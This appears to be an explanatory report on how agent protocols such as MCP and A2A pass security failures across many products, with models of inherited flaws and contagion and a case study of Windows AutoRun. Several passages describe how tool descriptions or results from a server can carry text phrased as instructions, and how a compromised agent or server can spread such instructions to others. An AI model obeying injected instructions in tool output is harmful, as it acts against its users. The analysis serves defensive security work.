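# How interoperability standards shape the spread of failures across AI agent ecosystems

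## How agent protocols work and what software inherits from them

An AI agent is an AI model set up to take actions by calling software tools, often over many steps, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or editing a file. The model itself produces only text and similar output, so other software has to turn that output into actions and return the results. The two sides need an agreed format for this, which an interoperability standard provides. Such a standard is any set of shared rules that lets independently built systems work together, whether it is set by a formal body or established through wide adoption. The leading standard for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Its spread raises the safety question of which failures thousands of agents come to share when they use the same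 protocol.

Developers share a protocol to reduce the number of integrations they have to build. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools took up to M × N custom integrations, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements its own side of the exchange once, for a total of M + N implementations. For 20 applications and 300 tools, that is 320 implementations instead of up to 6,000 custom integrations.

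A faulty custom connector breaks one pairing, but a fault in something that all 320 implementations rely on can affect every pairing at once. A repair can spread just as widely. For example, the July 2026 version of MCP requires client software to check which login service sent an authorisation response before acting on it. This closes a known security hole, and developers who update the protocol's ready-made code can get the check without knowing the hole existed.

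It is hard to say how many products are now built on this common base. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that most developers use instead of implementing the protocol themselves. This figure is not a count of users or installations. According to npm's *numeric precision matters*, npm, the package catalogue that distributes the TypeScript kit, counts every package file it successfully serves, including those that go to automated build servers, mirrors and analysis robots. In spring 2026, Amplifying recorded a 30- to 50-fold rise in daily downloads of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that lasted one week and then reversed, which it attributed to automated traffic. Downloads can also understate reach, since one remote server may serve a great many people. Anthropic's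 *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure closer to actual use, reporting that the MCP servers in Claude's own directory have millions of daily users.

### One tool call from start to finish

Three pieces of software take part in an MCP exchange. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers tools, and despite its name it may run on the user's own computer. The client is a connector inside the host, which creates a separate client for each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* follows a weather query through these parts:

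1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with an entry for each tool: a name (`weather_current`), a plain-language tool description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema of the inputs it accepts, here a required location and optional units.
2. The host merges the entries from all its servers into one list and makes that list available to the model.
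3. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model picks the tool on the strength of its description and writes the inputs: San Francisco, imperial units.
4. The host intercepts this output and works out which server owns the tool. The matching client sends that server a `tools/call` request with the name and the inputs.
5. The server runs its code and returns a line of text reporting 68°F and partly cloudy skies. The host adds the line to the conversation, and the model reads it before answering the user.

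The server's author controls both the tool description and the result, and both end up in the model's input. Li and colleagues say MCP partly separates data from instructions, because the model invokes typed operations with defined parameters. But descriptions and results can still contain free text, so a weather server can return a sentence phrased as an instruction.

Much therefore depends on the host. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists as its first design principle that servers should be "extremely easy to build", and it leaves consent, permissions and the separation of servers to the host. A server should not have access to the whole conversation or to other servers, but the model receives the tools of all the servers together.

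Messages travel by one of two transports. In the Model Context Protocol's stdio transport, the client starts the server as a program on the same computer, and the two exchange lines of text through the program's standard input and output, without a network. The server may have the same access to the computer as the user who started it, so a compromised server endangers that computer. The HTTP transport connects the client to a remote server over the web. One such server typically answers many clients, and if it is compromised, everyone connected to it is at risk.

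A second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) explains that an agent publishes a card listing its skills, interfaces and security requirements, and that other agents can then assign it tasks and follow their progress without seeing how it does the work.

### Five layers from which a product can inherit a failure

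"The protocol is insecure" can mean several things, because a finished product inherits other people's decisions at five layers. The examples in the table are invented.

| Layer | What the product takes from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rules that all software following the protocol must, should or may obey | The rules allow a server to reword its tool descriptions after a user has approved it. A recipe server does so overnight, and hosts everywhere load the new wording without asking. |
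| SDK | Ready-made code | A Python SDK crashes on one unusual character. Every server built with it crashes too, while servers written in Go carry on. |
| Default setting | What the software does when nobody changes a setting | A server template accepts connections from the whole network. Forty firms copy the template and leave that line alone. |
| Registry | Packages, servers or skills from a public catalogue | Someone publishes `calender-sync` next to the genuine `calendar-sync`, and hurried developers install it. |
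| Operator's deployment | The accounts, keys and network around the running software | A hosting firm runs 300 customers' servers under one administrator key, and an employee leaks the key. |

Flaws in each layer affect different users and need different fixes. A flaw in the specification affects conforming products in every programming language, and fixing it requires a new version that implementers then have to adopt. An SDK flaw affects only that SDK's users, and one patch can fix it for everyone who installs the update. Defaults usually ship inside an SDK or a template, but they are treated here as a separate layer because the code behind a harmful default is working correctly. Changing a default protects new installations but may break old ones that depend on it.

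The registry layer has few safeguards. Li and colleagues note that MCP has no mandatory review of servers before publication and that people typically install them straight from source repositories. Deployment is the most local layer when a firm runs its own server, but not when many servers share a hosting platform. In the July release post, the head of technology at one hosting company mentions running thousands of MCP servers on its platform, and a mistake in such a platform could affect all of them.

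Li and colleagues study Agent Skills, a format for teaching an agent a task through a folder of written instructions and optional scripts. They separate the properties that the specification fixes from those it leaves to each product. For example, the same skill file runs in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the machine, on one Anthropic product and with the user's full local privileges on another. How well a skill is isolated therefore depends on the particular deployment, so the format shouldn't be blamed for poor isolation. The same check works for MCP. If another product follows the same rules and doesn't have the failure, the rules alone did not cause it.

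Clashing tool names are an example of a failure at the specification layer. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a name need only be unique within one server, so a host connected to two servers may find two tools called `search`. The maintainers recommend but do not require that the host distinguish them, for instance by adding a prefix. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, trace the risk to the absence of any mandatory check that binds a tool to its provider. They measured how often a call reaches the wrong provider under several plausible rules for resolving the clash. The outcome depends on the rule a host applies, so individual hosts can still contain this weakness in the specification.

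### Design weakness or implementation bug

A design weakness is a risk that is present when software works exactly as designed, while an implementation bug is a risk that arises because code departs from its design. The distinction is less clear when applied to a real protocol rule.

Suppose a server offers a tool for looking up customer records over HTTP on the public internet and doesn't require a login. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current specification, includes the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." In such documents, MUST in capitals marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks one that an implementer may set aside for good reason, and OPTIONAL marks a free choice. The server breaks no rule on that page and its code works as its author intended, so on this evidence the missing login is a design weakness rather than a coding error.

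In their rules on tools, the Model Context Protocol maintainers write that servers MUST "implement proper access controls". A server that hands customer records to strangers plainly has none, so its openness is a bug that violates the specification. But the maintainers don't define "proper". A server that publishes weather forecasts arguably needs no login, and one inside a company network may reasonably rely on the firewall. Whether a server conforms therefore depends on its data and its network, neither of which is visible in the protocol's messages. A conformance test, which checks whether software does what a specification requires, could not settle the question by exchanging messages with the server.

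Both descriptions can apply to the same server. The specification has a design weakness because it lets a server with no login count as complete, and the operator who meant the records to be private has made a deployment mistake. Neither involves a faulty line of code, so patching a bug won't fix the problem. Either the maintainers have to make login mandatory, SDKs have to turn it on by default, or every operator has to add it separately. By contrast, a server that has a login but accepts expired credentials has an ordinary bug, because the Model Context Protocol maintainers forbid this. Correcting the code fixes it.

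The requirement for user consent is similarly ambiguous. The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". However, this "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives such words their defined meanings only when they are in capitals. The rules on tools do use capitals, but they state only that a human SHOULD be able to deny a tool call. The developer of a host that runs every tool without asking can therefore argue that it conforms. The specification also acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

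### Three routes, with or without an attacker

Failures reach many products by three routes, which behave differently as the number of connected systems grows. An inherited flaw is a weakness that many products have because they share a specification, an SDK or a default. Contagion occurs when a failure in one system causes the same failure in systems connected to it. Delegated access lets one system act on a user's account in another, so anyone who compromises the first system can use that access. Contagion and delegated access require a connection between systems, but the same inherited flaw can affect two companies that have never exchanged a message.

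Software can also inherit a failure without an attacker, most simply when a component's owner withdraws it. Li and colleagues recount the end of ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier way of connecting OpenAI's chatbot to outside services. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and shut the whole mechanism down on 9 April. By most accounts, the mechanism was more secure than its successors, as plugins were reviewed before publication and ran no code on the user's machine. That security did not protect developers whose products depended on plugins from the shutdown.

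A breaking update does similar damage even though the protocol remains in use. Until July 2026, an MCP client opened with a handshake. According to a preview of the new version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server replied with a session number, which every later request had to carry and which tied the client to one copy of the server. The July version removes both so that any copy can answer any request, a welcome change for operators of large services. However, a shop server that stored each customer's basket under the session number now has to issue its own basket number and rely on the model to pass it back with each call. The project acknowledged that developers who relied on session numbers would face extra work to migrate.

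Old and new software can also misinterpret each other's messages. Some older servers never check that a handshake took place, so they may accept a new-style tool call and process it under the old rules. The maintainers recommend that a client first send a harmless query to identify the server's version, because a clear failure then is better than a misread command later. A2A also changed substantially when version 1.0 froze in March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong in its details, even the address where an agent publishes its card.

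Notice periods soften such shocks. Under a policy introduced with the July release, a feature that the Model Context Protocol maintainers mark for removal keeps working for at least twelve months. In November 2026 the maintainers also moved to a fixed schedule of two specification releases a year. The next is due on 30 March 2027, with trial versions of the main SDKs due about six weeks earlier. If an SDK is late, the specification will still come out on its date, and developers who depend on that SDK will have to wait for it.

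## Models of how a shared standard spreads failure

Simple models can show why inherited flaws and contagion behave differently as more systems adopt one protocol, and why developers may leave a known weakness in place long after a fix exists. The worked examples use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose 100 products connect to outside tools. In one case, each product has its own custom connector, and each connector has an independent 2% chance per year of a critical flaw. In the other, all 100 products use one SDK, which has the same 2% chance. In both cases, a flaw takes down every product that contains it.

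| In any one year | 100 separate connectors | One shared SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of affected products | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no product fails | 13% | 98% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | 0.003%, or about once in 29,000 years | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Effectively zero | 2% |

With separate connectors, there are one to three failures in most years. With the shared SDK, everything fails in one year out of 50 on average, and there are no failures in the other years.

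Whether that is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If one firm's booking agent stops working, its customers can go to a competitor, but if every booking agent stops in the same week, customers have nowhere to go and all the firms need the same few specialists. Insurers also dislike correlated failures. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006), a review of research on security incentives, cites them as one reason the market for cyber-insurance stayed small.

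Shared code can also get more careful review than each of 100 small teams could give its own code. If this cuts the SDK's yearly risk tenfold, to 0.2%, the expected number of affected products falls from 2 to 0.2 a year. But all 100 products would still fail together about once in 500 years, nearly 60 times as often as ten or more separate connectors would fail together.

### Separate programs, same mistakes

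The 29,000-year figure holds only if separate connectors fail independently. Engineers once made the same assumption about safety-critical software. They hoped to have several teams write the same program, then run all the versions and take a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption with students at two universities, who wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system. The programs were very reliable. On a million random inputs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts, and on some inputs eight failed at once.

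AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have been expected to fail on about 115 inputs in a million, but the researchers counted 429. One geometric error explained most of the overlap. Many programs, across all three languages, computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about comparing angles.

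Using more than one model helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

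Developers who ask the same few models to write their connectors may therefore get the same mistakes without sharing any code. These experiments probably overstate the overlap, though, because every program performed the same task. A calendar connector and a database connector share less, mainly routine work such as storing credentials and checking inputs.

Even a modest overlap in mistakes makes large joint failures much more likely. Suppose that 30 of the 100 connector authors make the same mistake, which has a 1% yearly chance of coming to light, and that each of the 100 connectors also has a separate 1.7% yearly risk. The expected number of affected products is still 2 a year, but ten or more fail together about once a century, instead of once in 29,000 years if failures were independent. The shared SDK is then only twice as likely as the separate connectors to cause a large joint failure,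 although its failure affects all 100 products rather than about 30.

Diversity still has some value when failures overlap. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But an agent product normally has only one connector for each tool, so it can't use majority voting. Diversity among connectors limits how many products fail at once without making any individual product more reliable.

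### Contagion and its threshold

Unlike an inherited flaw, contagion depends on what each compromised system does next, which epidemiologists summarise in the reproduction number R. This is the average number of further systems that one compromised system goes on to compromise:

R = contacts × chance of transmission per contact

Suppose a compromised agent sends messages to 10 others before its owner cleans it up, and each message has a 0.2 chance of compromising the recipient. Each compromised agent then compromises 10 × 0.2 = 2 others on average (R = 2), so the number of new cases doubles each round and reaches about 1,000 in the tenth.

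If 60% of agents come with a safer default that blocks the attack, only four of the 10 contacts can catch it, so R is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Each round is smaller than the last, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches five on average, including the first. The other 40% of agents are as vulnerable as before, but they also benefit because the attack seldom reaches them. If the weakness were instead an inherited flaw that attackers exploited directly, the default would not help that 40%.

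In general, an outbreak dies out once the protected share exceeds 1 − 1/R, which is half when R is 2. Much of the benefit of protection goes to other people, so each owner has a reason to leave the effort to everyone else. Anderson and Moore compare this with parents who skip a vaccination and rely on herd immunity. Protection that is on by default avoids the problem because the owner doesn't have to do anything. Microsoft's restriction of USB AutoRun, which had let Windows start programs from a memory stick, was a practical test of this idea.

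Near the threshold, the result is sensitive to the assumption that the safer default blocks every attempt. If it blocks only 80% of them, R is 10 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 1.04, and the outbreak grows slowly instead of dying out.

The calculation also gave every agent the same number of contacts, while real networks have hubs. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied a model in which infected computers recover and can catch the virus again. An infection persists if its spreading rate, the rate of infection divided by the rate of cure, exceeds a threshold:

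threshold = average of k ÷ average of k²

Here k is the number of links a computer has. Squaring k gives hubs a heavy weight, because a hub is both more likely to catch an infection and able to pass it to more computers.

For example, suppose 99% of agents have 9 contacts and the other 1% have 109. The average is still 10, but the average of k² is 199 instead of 100. With the same 0.2 chance of transmission, the effective R is 0.2 × 199 ÷ 10, or about 4 rather than 2. Giving a random 60% of agents a safer default lowers R only to 1.6, so the outbreak continues. Protecting just the 1% with 109 contacts lowers R by almost exactly the same amount.

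In a scale-free network a few nodes have very many links, and the average of k² grows without limit as the network gets bigger. The threshold therefore falls to zero in an infinite network, where any infection, however weak, can persist. Finite networks have a low threshold. For a million computers in the kind of network the two physicists simulated, their formula gives a threshold spreading rate of about 0.05, compared with 0.17 if every computer had the average number of links. According to a later review, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), protecting nodes at random reduces infection too slowly to raise the threshold much.

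Two results make this less alarming. A slow-spreading infection may persist but reach very few nodes. At a spreading rate of 0.05, the formula for a very large network gives about 0.25% of them. Hubs also make good targets for protection. *Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) simulated a faster infection and found that protecting the best-connected 16% of nodes was enough to end it. On a real map of 6,313 internet nodes, protecting a random 25% cut the infection level by less than half.

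A busy agent server is a hub in this sense only if harm can travel both to and from its clients, for instance when clients can store text there that other clients' agents later read. A weather server with 10,000 clients can send all of them a malicious instruction, but if no client can alter the server, none can reinfect it, and the broadcast ends when someone repairs the server. Package registries such as npm have a different kind of hub, a package that many others depend on.

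### The monoculture argument

Security researchers argued about the dangers of sharing software long before agents existed. In September 2003 Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, in *CyberInsecurity*, described Microsoft Windows as a monoculture, like a region that plants a single crop. (The term was older: Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, gives probable credit to the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, who used it in 1997.) The argument runs as follows:

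1. Society depends on networked computers, and their number is growing fastest among people with little security expertise.
2. Nearly all of these computers have the same vulnerabilities, because they run the same software. Windows made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.
3. An attack that works on one computer can therefore cascade to the rest. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because they had to guess very little about their targets.
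4. Spare computers don't help. They protect against random faults, but a backup with the same vulnerability falls to the same attack.
5. Protection therefore requires different kinds of system, so that no single attack can reach them all.
6. Users can't bring this about themselves, because they need to exchange files with everyone else and their applications tie them to Windows. Governments should therefore intervene.

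The fourth step is the strongest, and it applies directly to agents. If a company runs three copies of a flawed MCP server, all three have the flaw. The third step is weaker, because having the same software doesn't make computers equally easy to reach. Schneier (2010) made this objection in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, although he had co-written the 2003 report. He pointed out that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion potential victims. The others had different firewalls, patches and settings.

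Schneier also thought that the report had understated the drawbacks of diversity. He argued that running two operating systems takes more expertise than running one, and that experts can secure a single system better than less skilled staff can configure two. Two varieties also offer little protection, since South American potato crops are resilient because they include hundreds. Computers that communicate need common protocols in any case. He advised putting more effort into securing the system that everyone shares.

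Two Cornell computer scientists went further. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. They had run a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, distinguishes three kinds of attack:

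- **Configuration attacks** exploit careless settings. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one configuration well and install it everywhere.
- **Technology attacks** exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, but automated diversity can blunt them. For example, an operating system can arrange each computer's memory at random, so that an attack written for one arrangement usually crashes the program instead of taking control.
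- **Trust attacks** start from one compromised computer and exploit the trust that others place in it. Diversity makes these easier, because the attacker can choose the weakest computer as a way in.

All three have counterparts in agent systems. A safe default in an SDK gives thousands of developers a well-prepared configuration without any effort on their part. A coding error in the SDK exposes all of them to a technology attack. Trust attacks matter because an MCP host pools its servers' tools. If a host uses ten servers, each with an independent 2% yearly chance of compromise, there is an 18% chance that at least one is compromised during the year, even if all ten come from different suppliers.

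According to the workshop report, "Standards are a form of monoculture." Automated diversity can randomise the software beneath an interface, but this doesn't help when the interface itself has unwise rules. For example, if the specification allows a server to reword its tool descriptions after approval, diverse code would not prevent it. The case for diversity is therefore stronger at the SDK layer, where several independent implementations can limit the reach of a coding error, than at the specification layer, which exists to provide some uniformity.

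The best argument for sharing code is that flaws can be repaired faster. Suppose that an SDK's maintainers can fix a flaw and get the fix into every product within 10 days, while developers who maintain separate connectors take 100 days. Flaws in the SDK then cause an expected 20 product-days of exposure a year (a 2% yearly chance of a flaw × 100 products × 10 days), compared with 200 for the separate connectors. The advantage disappears if the products built on the SDK also take 100 days to install the update.

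### Why a better version can go unused

Installing an update is harder when the fix changes the protocol, because a new protection may do little until the systems at the other end support it too. In a simple game that illustrates this, each developer can stay with the old version, which yields 0, or move to a more secure one. Moving yields 1 if nobody else moves and 5 if everybody does, minus 3 for switching in either case.

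| Developer's choice | Nobody else moves | Everybody else moves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Move | 1 − 3 = −2 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

A developer who moves alone loses 2, and one who goes back after everyone has moved gives up 2. It is therefore stable for nobody to move or for everybody to move, although every developer prefers the second outcome. If the return rises evenly with the share of others who have moved, a developer gains by moving once more than half of them have moved. The game leaves out differences between developers, some of whom may have much more to lose from an attack.

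Anderson and Moore explain why protocols often start in the worse position. A company building a new platform has to attract the makers of complementary products, and security requirements make their work harder. The company therefore tends to neglect security at first, and often adds too much later to lock customers in. Buyers can't tell secure software from insecure software, so they won't pay extra for security. MCP's stated aim of making servers extremely easy to build fits the early part of this account, although that aim is also reasonable in its own right.

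According to the same review, SSH and IPsec, two protocols for secure connections, spread because a firm gained from using them internally even if no other firm did. In the game, raising the return on moving alone from 1 to 4 makes it worthwhile to go first, so "nobody moves" is no longer stable. An SDK that handles most of the implementation and cuts the cost from 3 to 0.5 has the same effect. *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) applied this reasoning to real networks by simulating whether internet providers would find it worthwhile to adopt safer ways of routing traffic.

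In October 2026 Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, argued that agent protocols could fall into this trap and that delay makes escape harder. They cite the internet, whose early designers trusted one another and gave security little priority. Secure alternatives, such as encrypted web connections, then took decades to spread. DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address book against forgery, dates from 2005 and still has single-digit adoption. The paper attributes the slow spread to practical obstacles, such as disruption and the need to keep old systems working, and economic ones, such as the small benefit to early adopters.

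For this argument to hold in the game, delay must raise the cost of moving or make coordination harder. The cost may rise as products accumulate code that relies on the old version. At a cost of 4 instead of 3, three quarters of the others have to move before joining them is worthwhile. Above 5, moving isn't worthwhile even if everyone does it, so the better outcome is no longer stable. Growth also makes coordination harder at a constant cost, since half of 20 developers can agree on a date much more easily than half of 20,000. ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, switched protocols on 1 January 1983, when its old one was permanently disabled. Such a switch is much easier on a small network with one sponsor.

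Bucknall and colleagues see early signs of the problem in MCP. In November 2025 its maintainers introduced a better way for clients to identify themselves to login services, but kept the error-prone older method as a fallback for compatibility. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that the official SDKs pass a stdio server's launch command to the operating system without checking it. One proposed remedy, launching only verified servers, would have broken the launch process for every existing stdio server. This second case is less clear evidence, because Anthropic did not accept that MCP had a vulnerability and held that the makers of host applications were responsible for safeguards. Avoiding disruption to existing servers may therefore not have been the main reason for leaving the design alone.

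The paper acknowledges that it does not show that MCP already has a security deficit. Its historical cases are mostly protocols known for slow adoption, and SSH is a counterexample. MCP's maintainers can still revise its foundations, as they did when they removed sessions in July 2026, though products may take longer to adopt such changes. Protection may also come from the underlying models, which developers update often, because a model that resists malicious instructions needs no change to the protocol. For some weaknesses, nobody yet has a reliable fix to retrofit.

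### What the models need from measurement

The models show which quantities matter but don't provide their values. For inherited flaws, researchers would need to know how many products run each SDK version, the yearly chance of a critical flaw, and how much the mistakes in separately written code overlap. Download counts don't measure any of these. For contagion, they would need to know how many other systems an agent can affect, how often an attempt succeeds, how long a compromise lasts, and how unevenly the connections are spread. Changing one guess, from a default that blocks every attack to one that blocks 80%, turned a shrinking outbreak into a growing one.

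According to Schneider's workshop report on the Windows debate, researchers without access to classified information did not know how common each kind of attack was, and no measure of diversity could predict which attacks diversity would stop. The costs and returns in the migration game are even harder to observe, because they differ between firms and firms rarely publish them.

Without such figures, the models can show that a safer default could stop an outbreak among agents, but not that any real agent network has an R above 1. They also can't show whether MCP has made agents safer or more dangerous overall. That would require comparing MCP with the connectors developers would otherwise have written, including how many flaws those connectors would have had and how long the flaws would have taken to fix.

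## USB AutoRun and browser plugins as historical tests

The models in the previous section lack measured values, but a few are available from the history of Windows. In 2011 Microsoft changed one default setting on hundreds of millions of computers and counted infections before and after, which is close to an experiment on how much a default matters. Browser plugins posed a related danger because they let a web page call ordinary programs on the visitor's computer. No single company could withdraw them, and retiring them took most of a decade.

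### How a USB stick could start a program

AutoRun began as a convenience for people installing software from CDs. The publisher put a text file called `Autorun.inf` in the disc's top folder. As Microsoft's *Creating an AutoRun-Enabled Application* explains, when someone inserted a disc, Windows looked for this file and started the program it named (on a line such as `open=setup.exe`). Publishers had a commercial reason to support AutoRun because, according to Microsoft's *Creating an AutoRun-enabled CD-ROM Application*, a CD-ROM product had to do so to carry the Windows 95 logo.

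Unlike a factory-pressed CD, a USB stick can be written to by any computer. A worm, which is malware that copies itself between computers, could save itself on a stick with an `Autorun.inf` file that listed it as the program to run. The next Windows computer to use the stick would start the worm, which then copied itself to every stick plugged in afterwards.

Schouwenberg (2009), a researcher at the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, described how Microsoft had tightened this behaviour in stages. In early releases of Windows XP, plugging in the stick was enough to run the program. From XP's second service pack (a large bundle of updates), the user also had to open the drive in the file browser. Windows Vista instead displayed a menu called AutoPlay, but the option to run the program was preselected.

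Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008, exploited the AutoPlay menu in Windows. Cohen's *Improvements to AutoPlay* shows the menu for an infected USB stick of photographs. It has two entries for opening the folder to view files. One is the genuine Windows command, and the other starts the worm. Cohen concedes that even a careful, knowledgeable person could easily pick the wrong one.

AutoRun was a Windows default, not part of the USB standard. The standard governs how a device identifies itself and exchanges data with a computer, but not what the computer does with the files on the device. Macs read the same USB sticks and ignored `Autorun.inf`. The nearest counterpart in MCP is therefore a host that runs tools without asking, rather than a rule in the specification.

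### An optional fix and then an automatic one

At first, users could not fully turn AutoRun off. In January 2009 US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, warned in *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly* that a computer set up according to Microsoft's instructions might still run code when the user clicked the drive's icon. This was an implementation bug, and the following month Microsoft released a fix that made the off setting work but did not change the default.

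The default changed in three steps:

1. **April 2009.** Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) announced that the forthcoming Windows 7 would no longer offer to run programs from USB drives. Christopher (2009), in *Changes in Windows to meet changes in threat landscape*, attributed the decision to a marked rise since the start of the year in malware that abused the feature.
2. **August 2009.** Microsoft released the same change for XP and Vista, but users had to find it on the company's download site and install it themselves. The official advisory, Microsoft (2009), dates this to 25 August, although some later accounts give November.
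3. **February 2011.** Microsoft began distributing the change through automatic updates on 8 February.

The third step started slowly. A week later, Sean (2011) pointed out in *News of AutoRun's Death Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* that the update was still marked as optional on XP, so many computers would skip it. On 22 February, Microsoft changed the rollout so that most users with automatic updates no longer had to do anything. By 2 March, Mohan (2011) was telling readers in *Microsoft's Autorun update v2.1 now automatically deployed from Windows Update* to expect calls from relatives whose favourite USB program no longer started automatically.

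Microsoft classed the change as an "important, non-security update". Adam Shostack, a program manager at the company, defended the label in a post that accompanied the February release. Microsoft reserved the word "vulnerability" for accidental behaviour that lets someone break a system's security, and AutoRun's behaviour was documented and "by design". By the definitions used here, Shostack was right that AutoRun was not an implementation bug, but it was a design weakness, and he agreed that Microsoft should stop the misuse. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026 about MCP's stdio transport.

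Microsoft describes security updates as complete fixes for a problem and all its known variants, which is hard to promise when the problem is a feature that other companies use. Shostack wrote that Microsoft did not want to shut AutoRun off "without a conversation" with those companies. Some organisations had a policy of widely installing only what came through Windows Update, so the optional download did not reach them for 17 months. Asked why Microsoft had waited, a manager there told The Register that the industry had needed time to move to newer technology (*Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets*, 2011).

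Schouwenberg had proposed a compromise allowing AutoRun on writable media only for digitally signed programs. Microsoft chose a stricter rule with no exception for signed programs. Cohen said this was because Windows could not determine whether a manufacturer, a person or malware had put an entry on the drive.

### What happened to infections

By May 2011, infections by malware that used AutoRun had fallen by 59% on XP and 74% on Vista compared with 2010, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011). These are rates per scanned computer, so people replacing XP machines cannot explain the fall. The counts come from the Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free program that Microsoft distributes mainly with its updates.

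Press reports that week gave different figures for the drop in infections. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) put the largest figure in its headline, while Engadget's *Microsoft to malware* (2011) reported a fall of 68%. Most of the difference comes from the choice of baseline and Windows version.

| Fall by May 2011 | Windows versions | Compared with |
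|---|---|---|
| 59% and 74% | XP and Vista | 2010 |
| 62% | XP with service pack 3 | January 2011 |
| 68% and 82% | Vista with service packs 1 and 2 | January 2011 |
| 68% | All versions together | May 2010 |

Microsoft's later figures support the January comparison. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 11* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011), part of a twice-yearly survey of threats, gives a fall of 62% to 82% between January and May on supported versions of XP and Vista. A post by the company's Japanese security team, *Windowsの自動実行機能 (Autorun) の無効化の効果について考える* (2011), pairs 62% for XP with 74% for Vista, apparently taking one number from each set.

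The baseline matters because infections had peaked before the automatic update in February. The Register reports about 1.8 million infections in June 2010 and a little over 400,000 in May 2011, a fall of 78%, but some of that decline may have come before the update. The January figures mostly avoid this problem because they start from the month before the update.

The June 2010 peak came ten months after Microsoft had made the protection available as an optional download. The automatic update made the same change to Windows, but users no longer had to look for it. Faulhaber and colleagues report that more than 500 million computers installed the update after it became automatic.

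### How good an experiment it was

A drop in infections after an update doesn't prove that the update caused it. Windows 7 is a comparison case because it already had the safer default and gained nothing from the update. Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* reported little change in infections on Windows 7 or on XP with service pack 2, which Microsoft no longer supported.

Faulhaber and colleagues give figures for Rimecud, one of the worms that relied most on AutoRun. After the update, the number of computers cleaned of it per thousand scans fell by 2.7 on XP, by 1.3 and 2.2 on the two versions of Vista, and by only 0.1 on Windows 7. The small fall on Windows 7 partly reflects its much lower starting rate of Rimecud. *Breaking up the Romance between Malware and Autorun* (Stewart, 2011), a post that accompanied the update, reports that XP users were nearly ten times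 as likely as Windows 7 users to have an infection of this type. If that ratio held for Rimecud, the same proportional fall as on XP would have been about 0.3 on Windows 7, not far from the 0.1 observed.

Infection rates for all malware provide a stronger comparison. In the second quarter of 2011, they rose on Windows 7, mainly because several other viruses and worms were spreading. Most of those also increased on XP and Vista, yet the overall rates there fell. A general decline in malware would have lowered the rate on Windows 7 too.

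Stewart also compared exposure with infection. In an average month of 2010, Microsoft's free antivirus program detected one of the AutoRun worms, including blocked attempts, for 13% of its users on XP and 9% on Windows 7. Exposure was about 1.4 times as high on XP, while infection was nearly ten times as high. The default probably explains part of this gap, but Windows 7 also had other protections, and its users may have been more careful. Stewart wrote that causation was hard to establish.

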